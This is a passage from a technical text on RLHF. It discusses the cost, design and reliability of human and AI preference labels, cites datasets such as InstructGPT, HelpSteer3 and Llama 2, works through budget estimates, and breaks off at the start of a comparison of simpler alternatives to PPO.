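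One project can combine several of these jobs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset for which NVIDIA hired labellers to compare answers from 17 language models. Labellers score each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, so they can't declare a tie, but they can reject both answers as invalid. Under the guidelines, they also rate each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and the helpfulness ratings determine the preference. An answer rated two or more points above the other is "much better", and a gap of less than one point makes it only "slightly better".

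Each labeller can also tick any of 12 boxes for specific faults, such as repetition or an unwarranted refusal. The labeller then writes 50 to 250 words explaining each answer's helpfulness rating and another 10 to 50 explaining the preference, a total of 110 to 550 words for each pair of answers.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), labellers read a question, some Wikipedia passages and a model's answer. They highlighted the shortest span of text containing each error and labelled the span as irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, inconsistent with the passages or impossible to verify from them. For an inconsistent fact, they also identified the sentence that contradicted it. They then listed any missing information and corrected the answer with as few edits as possible.

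Developers don't always train on the detail they collect. Anthropic's labellers recorded the strength of each preference on an eight-point scale. According to a passage quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose their training data, Anthropic left out comparisons with the weakest grade of preference and treated the rest as equal two-way choices. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT scored each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content or harmful advice, but the reward model's loss uses only the order of the answers. OpenAI used the other details to evaluate finished models, but a developer who only wants a reward model of this kind could leave them out of the labelling form.

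### Ranking four to nine answers

OpenAI's labellers first scored each answer separately. On a second screen they ranked all the answers to the prompt, and the instructions encouraged ties between answers of similar quality. Ouyang and colleagues dropped the tied pairs before training. Each of the 33,207 training prompts produced 6 to 36 pairs, for a total of roughly 199,000 to 1.2 million before ties were removed.

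These pairs are not independent. If a labeller ranks answer A above B and B above C, then A is automatically above C, so the third pair adds nothing. Nine answers can stand in $9! = 362{,}880$ different orders. A complete order without ties therefore carries at most

$$\log_2 9! \approx 18.5 \text{ bits}$$

whereas 36 independent choices could carry up to 36 bits.

| Answers ranked | Pairs | Most information in the order | Most information per answer read |
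|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 bits | 1.1 bits |
| 6 | 15 | 9.5 bits | 1.6 bits |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 bits | 2.1 bits |

Ranking nine answers is efficient because the labeller reads the prompt and each answer once and can provide up to four times as much information per answer as in a two-way choice. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how long a ranking took, and the advantage shrinks if people order nine answers less reliably than two.

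A single mistake can also affect several pairs. If a labeller misreads the best of nine answers and ranks it last, eight of the 36 pairs become wrong. One person's taste also influences all 36, so counting pairs overstates how much human judgement is behind them.

Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs from the rankings into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each answer in a nine-way ranking appears in eight pairs, so the model could learn from the same answer in eight separate updates. They therefore kept all pairs from one prompt in the same batch, so that the model scored each of the nine answers once and was updated once, using the loss for all 36 pairs. This stopped the overfitting, greatly improved accuracy on validation data and took much less computing.

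The loss also divides each prompt's total by its number of pairs, because otherwise a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as one with four. A batch held 64 prompts, so it could contain up to 2,304 comparisons but only 576 different answers.

### The main collections

The sizes of published datasets are hard to compare because each project counts something different.

| Collection | Size | What labellers provided |
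|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 33,207 training prompts | An order of 4 to 9 answers |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, 2022 | About 160,000 comparisons | A graded choice between two answers |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Over 1 million comparisons | A graded choice between two answers |
| Chinese data in "Secrets of RLHF", 2023 | 39,000 pairs | A choice between two answers |
| "Fine-Grained Human Feedback", 2023 | About 3,350 answers | Marked errors, missing information and a corrected answer |
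| HelpSteer3, 2025 | 40,476 pairs of answers | Graded choices with reasons, from 3 to 5 people for each pair |

OpenAI hired its 40 or so contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small to stay in close contact with people who did the work full-time. They publish no pay rates, although 17 of the 19 labellers who answered a survey agreed that the pay was fair. They say most comparisons had only one labeller "for cost reasons". They still call the cost of alignment, including data collection, modest compared with pretraining, but give no dollar figure for data collection.

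Anthropic describes how it collected human rankings in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers talked with a model that gave two answers at each turn. The worker chose one and continued the conversation from there, so one conversation could provide several comparisons. Later in the project, Anthropic retrained its reward models and policies about once a week with new feedback. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that this led to substantially higher ratings from crowdworkers.

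Meta collected much more data for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 14 weekly batches, which generally grew as more labellers joined and became faster. Meta also increased the share of conversations with several turns, so later comparisons took more reading on average.

In later batches, labellers also rated one answer "significantly better" less often, and more often marked the two as negligibly different or said they were unsure. Meta attributes this to its improving models, which more often produced two good answers.

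A weaker preference makes each label less informative. Suppose a share $p$ of labellers prefers the better of two answers. The number of independent votes needed to identify it with a given confidence is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

This is about 1.8 when $p$ is 80% and 24 when it is 60%, so the closer pair needs about 13 times as many votes, at the same cost per vote. Training a reward model doesn't require certainty about every pair, since the model averages over many, but its training data also become noisier as pairs get closer.

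Zheng and colleagues had labellers compare answers for their Chinese reward model but used Anthropic's public comparisons for the English one. A dataset that was expensive to create can be free to reuse, so a research project's spending doesn't show what its labels originally cost.

HelpSteer3 used over 6,400 labellers in 77 countries and regions. Its 40,476 pairs each received three to five labels, for a total of about 121,000 to 202,000 separate judgements, not counting those for discarded pairs. Scale AI managed the general, science and programming work, and the company Translated managed the work in languages other than English. Labellers needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for programming, and fluency for the other languages. Specialists in these three areas labelled 54% of the pairs.

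The paper describes how the two companies set pay but gives no rates. Scale AI adjusts pay for expertise and local living costs, while Translated pays at least the local minimum wage. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model had come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The best-documented collections are therefore small or several years old, and few have a published price.

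Graded preferences can also be hard to compare when different companies collect them. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI's labellers mostly gave clear preferences, with peaks at −2 and 2, while the final scores from Translated's labellers clustered near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained people to use the scale differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier for all the models. The source of those prompts can't explain the difference on its own, because the programming prompts, which had the clear peaks, also came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with early versions of ChatGPT. If the companies used the scale differently, a reward model trained on the grades would learn partly from each company's habits.

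### What agreement rates measure

Most projects judge the quality of their labels by how often people agree.

| Who agreed, and on what | Agreement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's training labellers, on the better answer | 72.6% |
| Other labellers OpenAI hired without a screening test, on the better answer | 77.3% |
| OpenAI's researchers in earlier work, on the better summary | 73% |
| Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, on the better answer | About 63% |
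| Labellers in "Fine-Grained Human Feedback", on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | 83% |
| The same labellers, on whether a sentence had a factual error | 92% |
| The same labellers, on whether an answer was complete | 85% |

OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about as often as its contractors did, though on a different task. Much of the disagreement therefore probably comes from the difficulty of comparing answers, and hiring more careful people may not remove it. OpenAI's screening test selected labellers who agreed with the researchers' rankings, yet labellers who never took the test agreed with each other slightly more often than those it selected.

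If one answer in each pair really is better, the agreement rate gives an idea of how accurate individual labels are. Let $a$ be the chance that a labeller picks the better answer. Two independent labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

An agreement rate of 72.6% then corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%. A majority vote of three labellers would be right about 93% of the time, at three times the cost. A developer could instead use two labellers and keep only the pairs on which they agree. About 96% of those labels would be right, but the developer would lose 27% of the pairs.

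This calculation is optimistic because labellers often share the same mistakes. Two people who both prefer long answers will agree even when the longer answer is worse.

The higher agreement percentages for marked spans aren't directly comparable with those for rankings, because the rates of chance agreement differ. In Wu and colleagues' data, 75% of answers were incomplete, so two people guessing at random with those odds would agree 62.5% of the time. The 85% agreement between their labellers is therefore 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. For a two-way choice, where chance agreement is 50%, OpenAI's 72.6% is 45% of the way. Wu and colleagues also observed that their labellers agreed more on specific errors than on whole-answer comparisons. The labellers seldom agreed on the exact boundaries of an error, so the reward models learned from whole sentences or parts of sentences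 instead.

HelpSteer3 uses a measure called quadratic-weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

$D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average squared difference between two labellers' grades for the same pair of answers. $D_{\text{chance}}$ is what that average would be if the grades were matched at random. Because the differences are squared, grades of −3 and 3 count as a far worse disagreement than −1 and 1. The reported value is 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If individual grades vary about as much as the final ones do, two labellers typically differed by slightly less than one point.

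That figure describes the labels that remained after filtering. If five people give grades of −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3, the procedure keeps the three that agree most (−2, −2 and −1) and rounds their average to −2. If those three differ by more than two points, it drops the pair. Wang and colleagues credit this filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control, for the high agreement. The result shows that a developer can get consistent labels by paying for extra ones and discarding some, but it doesn't show that the original labellers agreed this closely.

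Filtering also assumes that disagreement is a mistake. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for labellers. They may apply the developer's standards to cases the developer has no time to judge, provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, or represent the public with some authority of their own to decide how a model should behave. High agreement is a good sign if labellers are applying a developer's standards or checking facts, but if they represent a varied population, some of their disagreement is information the developer needs.

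Both situations can occur in one answer to the career prompt. Labellers should agree on whether employers must offer sabbaticals, but may reasonably disagree on whether advice should be blunt or gentle. Paying for a third label helps with the factual claim, but a majority vote on tone hides the minority's preference. Coyne recommends separating such questions and collecting labels for each in the way that suits it, which supports rating qualities separately even when that costs more.

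### Six minutes for either kind of feedback

Wu and colleagues provide a rare direct comparison of labelling costs. They had the same group of workers mark the errors in a single answer to each question and, as a separate job, compare four answers to the same question in all six possible pairs. Each job took about six minutes per question and paid $1.65 on average, or $16.50 an hour. The base rate was $1.50 per question, plus 30 cents if there were three or more passages to read.

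| | Marking errors | Comparing whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged per question | 1 | 4 |
| Time per question | About 6 minutes | About 6 minutes |
| Pay per question | $1.65 | $1.65 |
| Time per answer | About 6 minutes | About 1.5 minutes |
| Labels for training, from about 2,850 questions | 15,438 parts of sentences and 5,011 sentences | 14,981 pairs |

Finer feedback was therefore no more expensive per question, which is evidence against the common assumption that it must cost more. But it took four times as long per answer, so marking all four answers to a question would have taken about 24 minutes, minus the time saved by reading the passages only once.

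Wu and colleagues give one rounded figure for both jobs, so it is also unclear how close the two times were. The workers who marked errors had the extra task of rewriting each answer. The researchers used these corrections to generate another 6,821 training pairs for a reward model that scores completeness, without asking anyone to compare those answers.

Both jobs were quicker than writing. Workers had spent about 15 minutes per question labelling a human-written answer for the dataset that supplied the questions.

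The setting made it easier to mark errors because the questions were factual, the relevant passages were on the screen, and the human-written answers averaged about 65 words. Workers could also consult a human-written answer as a reference. There are no passages for checking an answer to the career prompt, and errors in a long answer take longer to find. Long answers also take more reading to compare, but a labeller can sometimes stop as soon as one is obviously worse.

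The hourly rate doesn't include the researchers' time. Wu and colleagues manually reviewed about 70 attempts at a qualification test and selected 15 workers. They then checked the labels throughout the project and gave the workers feedback. Marking errors in about 3,350 answers cost roughly $5,500 in wages, at $1.65 per answer.

### A budget for 50,000 comparisons

Since few developers publish prices, a budget has to start from assumptions. Suppose a comparison takes six minutes, as a question did in that experiment, and a labeller earns $20 an hour. One label then costs $2. A set of 50,000 labels costs $100,000 and takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. In general, the cost is

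$$C = N \times L \times R \times \frac{t}{60} \times w$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons in each round, $L$ the number of labels for each comparison, $R$ the number of rounds, $t$ the minutes per label and $w$ the hourly pay. The expert rate of $100 an hour in the table is also an assumption.

| Plan, with 50,000 comparisons per round | Cost per comparison | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One label at $20 an hour | $2 | $100,000 |
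| Two labels at $20 an hour | $4 | $200,000 |
| One label at $100 an hour | $10 | $500,000 |
| Three rounds, one label at $20 an hour | $2 | $300,000 |
| Three rounds, two labels at $100 an hour | $20 | $3,000,000 |

Because the factors multiply, expert pay, double labelling and three rounds together raise the bill thirtyfold.

Expert pay has the largest effect on the total cost, but few projects need experts for every comparison. If half the labels need experts, the average rate is $60 an hour and the basic plan costs $300,000. Location also affects the rate. In HelpSteer3, 57% of the labellers for general questions were in the United States. For programming, 25% were in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt. Since Scale AI adjusts pay for local living costs, lower pay in some countries may offset part of the premium for programming skills.

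Six minutes per label may be too short for current answers. A typical HelpSteer3 comparison has about 2,600 characters of conversation and two answers of about 1,700 characters each, roughly 1,000 words in all. Reading all of this takes about four minutes at 250 words a minute, which leaves about two minutes to check facts or write an explanation. At 15 minutes per label, the basic plan would cost $250,000.

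The cost of double labelling depends on what the developer does with disagreements. If two labellers agree on 72.6% of pairs and the developer drops the rest, each usable comparison costs $4 divided by 0.726, or about $5.50. For $100,000, the developer could get either 50,000 comparisons with single labels that are 84% accurate or about 18,000 double-labelled comparisons that are 96% accurate, using the earlier estimates. OpenAI mostly chose more comparisons with single labels, while NVIDIA chose fewer comparisons with several labels each.

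Developers need new rounds of comparisons because the policy changes. Lambert writes that preference data works best when the answers come from the current family of models, since each model has its own patterns. Collecting data in rounds doesn't have to raise the total wages. A developer could split 50,000 comparisons into five rounds of 10,000 and still pay $100,000. Costs rise when old comparisons lose their value and each round needs a full new set, or when the two answers become so similar that more labels are needed.

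Companies that supply labellers also charge for recruitment and management. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, typically with weekly deliveries over six weeks. If all of that went to wages, it would pay for 250,000 labels at $2 each, or 25,000 comparisons with two expert labels each. Developers discard more of the early batches because the instructions and quality checks are still changing. If a quarter of all labels go unused, each usable label costs a third more.

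Scheduling adds a cost beyond wages. Developers may have to book programming or mathematics specialists weeks ahead, and the comparisons may still arrive on schedule when training is delayed. A team whose software isn't ready then pays for comparisons of a model it no longer wants to improve. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never contributed to a final model.

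For a small developer, these sums are far larger than the cost of computing. One PPO run for a 13-billion-parameter model cost $290 in 2023, so $100,000 would pay for about 345 runs. For a large developer, the cost of rankings can be small compared with that of pretraining. Even if each of InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings had taken half an hour at $20 an hour, wages would have come to about $330,000. This estimate is consistent with Ouyang and colleagues' description of the cost as modest compared with that of pretraining GPT-3.

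## How much fine-grained human ranking is needed

PPO needs one number for each rollout and works the same way wherever that number comes from. Rankings matter only in the previous stage, which uses them to train the reward model, and pairwise comparisons are enough for that. The case for finer labels is that they might produce a better model for the same money.

### From pairs to scores

Pairs remain common, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, because they are simple and fit standard models of choice. A two-way choice may seem too crude to produce a graded score, but the grades come from many choices taken together. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share $p$ of labellers prefers one answer, the gap between the two scores is

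$$r_1 - r_2 = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 95% of labellers prefer the first answer, the gap between the two answers' rewards is about 2.9, and if 60% do, it is about 0.4. No labeller has to say how much better the answer is. Most pairs have only one label, so in practice the reward model combines evidence from similar pairs.

DPO trains on the same pairs, but PPO needs fewer of them in one respect, because a reward model can score answers to prompts that no labeller has seen. In the DeepSpeed-Chat run with a 13-billion-parameter policy, one pass through the data required scores for answers to 131,900 prompts, which would have cost about $264,000 if people had provided them at $2 per judgement. DPO can learn only from prompts whose answers people have labelled, unless the developer also trains a reward model to label more.

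PPO may need more labels as the policy changes, because *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes the reward model as becoming "stale" when this happens. DPO's pairs also go out of date, so the cost of new comparisons depends mainly on how far a developer wants to move the policy beyond the answers that people have judged. The new labels can be simple pairs.

### More prompts or longer rankings

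A developer who can afford 48,000 judged answers could collect two answers to each of 24,000 prompts or four answers to each of 12,000. Meta chose many prompts with two answers each for Llama 2, while OpenAI chose to rank more answers per prompt for InstructGPT. *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches.

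The experiments started with Anthropic's public preference data, which has two answers per prompt, and added answers from the models Curie and Alpaca. A reward model ranked all the answers, and a second, larger one scored the finished policies. The researchers trained OPT-1.3B with three seeds and LLaMA-7B with one. They used two training methods: plain SFT on the top-ranked answer, and their earlier method, Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), which uses the whole ranking.

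| Policy and method | 24,000 prompts, 2 answers | 16,000 prompts, 3 answers | 12,000 prompts, 4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, PRO | 53.78 | 54.67 | 55.30 |
| OPT-1.3B, SFT | 52.63 | 54.18 | 55.06 |
| LLaMA-7B, PRO | 55.16 | 55.89 | 57.50 |
| LLaMA-7B, SFT | 54.63 | 55.53 | 56.13 |

Longer rankings did better in every row. They also did better with a budget one eighth the size, although ranking three answers was sometimes no better than ranking two at that budget. GPT-4's comparisons of the LLaMA models' answers supported the same conclusion. For example, OPT-1.3B trained with PRO on 12,000 prompts with two answers each scored 52.78. Doubling the number of prompts raised the score by 1.00, while doubling the number of answers per prompt raised it by 2.52.

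Much of the gain from longer lists probably came from having better answers to imitate, rather than from the ranking itself. SFT trains only on the top answer, yet it gained 2.43 points on OPT-1.3B from the longer lists, compared with 1.52 for PRO. The best of four answers is usually better than the best of two, especially when the extra answers come from different models. PPO doesn't imitate labelled answers, so a reward model trained on longer rankings may not bring the same benefit.

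The LLaMA figures are also noisy. With four answers per prompt, the score was 57.50 for 12,000 prompts but only 56.42 for 16,000, so differences of about a point may be due to chance. And because a reward model did the ranking, the experiment doesn't account for the time people take to rank four answers or the mistakes they make.

Song and colleagues also found that the number of prompts is a poor measure of their variety. They propose

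$$d = r_{\text{unique}}\, m^{0.5}$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts and $r_{\text{unique}}$ is the share of two-token sequences in the dataset that are distinct. Doubling the number of prompts raises $d$ by at most 41%, and by less if the new prompts repeat familiar phrases. The policy's score rose roughly in a straight line with $d$. But when they used word overlap to choose 6,000 additional prompts, $d$ rose only from 18.86 to 19.75, and the scores of the PRO models by between 0.07 and 0.64 points. A developer can't gain much from this kind of selection alone.

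Well-chosen pairs of answers may be a better use of effort than longer rankings. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) took the worse answer from each existing pair and had Claude 2 change only the parts that needed improvement. For example, it replaced iron with aluminium in an answer about the most common elements in the Earth's crust. The original and edited answers form a new pair, and the few differences between them show what was wrong. A reward model can then learn a separate score for each token.

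They trained LLaMA-7B with PPO, and Claude judged its answers against those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate was 46.5% for ordinary PPO, 51.2% for PPO with the edited pairs and one score per answer, and 51.6% with a score for each token. Nearly all the improvement came from the edited pairs, since the last 0.4 points are well within the reported error of 1.8. But scoring each token halved the time PPO took to reach its best result, from four hours to two. Claude models both edited the pairs and judged the answers, so the judge may have favored the editor's style.

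### Fourteen people in place of twenty

Graded answers can reduce the number of labels a developer needs to estimate how a population would respond. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics at family gatherings. Everyone answered on an 11-point scale. The researchers used the answers of up to 20 people to predict the distribution of the other 19 people's answers.

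The simple method counts how many people gave each score and moves the result slightly towards the average for all questions. The alternative is a small neural network that learns from earlier questions how each person's answers relate to everyone else's. If someone who usually gives harsh scores gives a neutral one, the network can predict that the others' scores will probably be positive, while the simple method can't use this information.

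The network's advantage grew with the number of possible answers on the scale. With only two, it needed about 17 people to match an average over 18. With five it needed about ten, and with eleven even fewer. When Kagrecha and colleagues used an error measure closer to a reward model's loss, the saving on the five-point scale fell to about 29%, or 14 people instead of 20.

The network also needs training data, which reduces the saving. In the paper's example, a developer has 10,000 questions. Averaging 20 scores for each takes 200,000 scores. With the network, 14 scores for each are enough, or 140,000, but training it takes another 20 scores for each of 1,000 questions, which adds 20,000. The total is 160,000, a saving of 20%. By the same arithmetic, the network reduces the number of scores only if there are more than about 3,300 questions.

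This saves money for a developer who already collects many opinions on each item, but RLHF projects rarely do. OpenAI had one labeller for most comparisons and NVIDIA had three to five, so there is little to aggregate. The experiment also used survey questions, and Kagrecha and colleagues trained no reward models, assuming instead that equally good labels would produce equally good ones. Their work is more useful as a criticism of the common practice of paying for graded answers and then reducing them to two-way choices.

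### AI labels with human corrections

Another way to save money is to use people only for the comparisons that an AI model finds difficult. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a procedure with repeated rounds:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, following short written criteria.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores the same pairs. The code sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's choice.
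3. Where the two agree strongly, the label stays. Where they disagree most, the code reverses the label without asking anyone. People label the next most doubtful pairs.
4. A new reward model trains on the more reliable AI labels and the human labels, with each human label repeated four times. The procedure then returns to the sorting step.

The experiments used Anthropic's dialogues and a set of Reddit summaries. On the dialogues, GPT-4o's labels were right 74.7% of the time by the paper's standard. With human labels for 6% of the pairs, the reward model's accuracy reached 89.6%. On the summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Labeling 6% of the 161,000 training dialogues, or about 9,700, would cost roughly $19,000 at $2 per label, compared with $322,000 for all of them.

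The choice of pairs mattered, since the same number of human labels on random pairs helped much less. Human labels were also essential. In a smaller test starting from GPT-4o mini, accuracy on the dialogues was about 75% after five rounds without human labels, compared with 87.7% for the full procedure.

Xu and colleagues then used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on each set of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each trained model's answers to those of the SFT model.

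| Labels | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o with 6–7% human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All "human" labels, after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |

The last two rows show a serious limitation of the experiment, which used no new human labels. The "human" corrections came from the existing datasets, after a reward model trained on all the original labels had reversed 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. The simulated labellers therefore never made a mistake by the paper's standard, and their answers followed patterns that a reward model had already been able to learn. Real labellers are much less consistent, as the agreement rates at Anthropic and OpenAI show, so accuracy near 90% would be hard to reach with new human labels.

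The experiment supports directing people to doubtful cases, but the 6% figure is probably too optimistic. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a related approach, in which carefully checked human preferences guide AI labelling over several rounds.

### Prices and win rates of AI labels

Lee and colleagues ran one of the earliest comparisons of human and AI labels, and it is still the cleanest. They trained one reward model on human preferences and another on preferences from Google's PaLM 2 Large for the same pairs of answers. PaLM 2 generated an assessment of both answers and then a probability that each was better, so its labels showed the strength of each preference at no extra cost. Because it tended to favor answers based on their position, the researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

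The policy was a much smaller PaLM 2 model, and the algorithm was a version of REINFORCE with a value model. People judged the finished policies. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first policy won.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels against SFT | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against SFT | 71% | 63% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |
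| Direct AI scores against SFT | 74% | 66% |

None of the differences between human and AI labels in the table is statistically significant. On prompts that test harmlessness, people rated 88% of answers harmless from the model trained on AI labels, 76% from the one trained on human labels and 64% from the one trained with SFT alone. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Training on both kinds of label together did no better than training on human labels alone.

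The method in the last row of the table uses no comparisons. During training, a small PaLM 2 model rated each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average rating weighted by the model's probabilities, rescaled to between −1 and 1. There was no reward model to train or to become stale. PPO could use the same kind of reward, which confirms that reinforcement learning needs a score, not a ranking. But the AI model has to judge every rollout, so the developer replaces a one-time labelling cost with a computing cost that grows with training.

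AI labels have become much cheaper since then. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic data at equal cost. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using SFT and then DPO, with two seeds for each setting.

| Data | Price per pair | Pairs for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | $1.30 | 769 |
| AI-generated, helpfulness | $0.0102 | About 98,000 |
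| AI-generated, summaries | $0.0194 | About 52,000 |

The AI judge voted 32 times on each pair, and those votes account for nearly the whole price. With a single vote, a helpfulness pair would have cost about a twentieth of a cent.

Spending $200 to $400 on AI-generated data brought the models close to their best results. Spending more helped little and sometimes made them worse. When the budget rose to $1,000, one model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and its responses more often ended mid-sentence. Human data never gave better results than AI-generated data at the same price. With $13,000 of human data from HelpSteer3, two of the three models did better on helpfulness than with any amount of AI-generated data. The next smaller human budget was $1,000, so human data may have matched AI-generated data at any price between the two. On summaries, human data still did worse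 at $13,000. Llama 3.1's best win rate was 59% with human data and 72% with AI-generated data.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because an AI model also wrote the conversations and answers in the cheaper data. The human data also varied widely in quality. Training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes made all three models worse than no training, while results with HelpSteer3 improved steadily as the budget grew.

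The price used for human data is a rough estimate from an older Anthropic project. HelpSteer3 must have cost more than $1.30 per pair, since at least three people judged each pair and wrote explanations, so the comparison understates the cost of its human data. On the other hand, an AI judge decided the win rates and may favor the kind of answer that other AI models write. Banerjee and colleagues had two members of their team judge 50 answers per task to check the AI judge's choices. The judge agreed with them 66% to 78% of the time, while the two agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summaries.

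Other datasets show similar agreement. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), an AI judge relabelled 155,577 public comparisons and matched the human choice 68% of the time. That is within the range of agreement between two people, but it doesn't show whether the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes as people.

### Good-or-bad labels and automatic checks

A developer may not need pairs either. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method that uses single answers labelled good or bad. Many products already collect such labels through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The method compares $z$, the same log-probability ratio used in the KL penalty, with $z_0$, an estimate of the policy's overall KL divergence from the reference model. A good answer has the value $\sigma(\beta(z - z_0))$ and a bad answer has the value $\sigma(\beta(z_0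 - z))$, where $\beta$ controls how quickly the value levels off. Training raises these values, so good answers become more likely and bad ones less likely. The two labels have separate weights, which can be adjusted when the data contains far more of one than the other.

Ethayarajh and colleagues reported results that matched or exceeded DPO's for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. PPO could also use these labels if the developer trained a reward model to predict the chance of a thumbs-up. But single labels depend on each person's standards. A strict user may reject an answer to the career prompt that a lenient one would approve, even though both might choose the same answer from a pair. Users who press the buttons may also differ from those who don't.

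Verifiable rewards remove the need for preference labels on tasks with a checkable result. Someone still has to write the tests or the answer key, but these can then score any number of rollouts. For the career prompt, a program could check that an answer contains exactly five ideas, but not whether they would help anyone regain their enthusiasm. A policy trained only on the count could therefore earn full reward with five useless ideas.

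Between these extremes, developers can write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have an AI model check each answer against it. Lambert describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without verifiable answers. Rubrics require fewer human judgements because people decide once what a good answer should contain, instead of comparing thousands of answers. This works best when people can state their criteria in advance.

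### Judgements that still need people

Human judgement is hardest to replace where people can recognize a good answer but can't write down a test for it, as with tone, humor, tact, useful advice and, for experts, the quality of new ideas. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that its best reward model, trained on scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses, agreed with the scientists on only about 61% of new pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Disagreement among the scientists may explain part of the low score, but a reward this weak would give PPO plenty of errors to exploit.

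Cheap AI labels also make systematic errors more dangerous, because a larger dataset doesn't remove them. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that people prefer an answer and the probability that the AI judge does. Let these probabilities be $p$ and $q$. If a developer estimates $p$ from $N$ independent AI votes, the average squared error is

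$$(q-p)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{N}$$

Suppose 60% of people prefer a concise answer to the career prompt over a padded one, but the AI judge picks the concise answer only 40% of the time. An estimate from a million AI votes would still be off by about 20 percentage points, while one from 100 human votes would typically be off by about five. A reward model trained on the AI votes would score the padded answer 0.4 points higher instead of 0.4 points lower, and PPO would make the policy's answers longer.

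People have biases too, and may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on human labels and policies trained on AI labels both wrote longer answers than the SFT model. A small set of careful human labels can still reveal where an AI judge differs from the people it is supposed to represent. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) treats human comparisons as a middle option, more informative than AI labels and cheaper than exact labels, so whether they are worth buying depends on how much information they add for their price.

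AI labels can also hide disagreement among people. In Banerjee and colleagues' data, about 92% of the AI judge's 32 votes on a typical helpfulness pair matched its majority choice. The label is therefore stable, but the votes all come from one model, so they are weak evidence of how 32 people would divide. To represent what a community thinks, Coyne recommends training on the percentage of people who prefer each answer instead of a majority label.

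With AI feedback, the choice of instructions also determines whose views count. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges answers by written principles, and Coyne points out that the developer's preferences enter through those principles. In a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, a group chosen to represent the public selects the principles instead. Selecting principles takes far fewer human judgements than ranking thousands of answers, but the model still determines how each principle applies to a particular answer.

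## Simpler training methods compared with PPO

Most alternatives to PPO omit part of it. RLOO, GRPO and ReMax drop the value model and judge an answer by comparing it with other answers to the same prompt. DPO also drops the rollouts and the separate reward model, so only the policy needs training. These methods are easier to run, but researchers have since documented failures of GRPO and DPO, some on tasks where PPO still performed well.

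### Comparing several answers to one prompt

REINFORCE, the algorithm from the translation experiments, can treat a whole answer as a single choice. Its update for one answer is

$$\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here $R$ is the total reward, including the KL penalty, and $\nabla$ is the slope with respect to the policy's parameters. The baseline $b$ is the reward that counts as neutral, so answers above it become more likely and answers below it less likely. As long as $b$ doesn't depend on the answer it is compared with, it leaves the average update unchanged:

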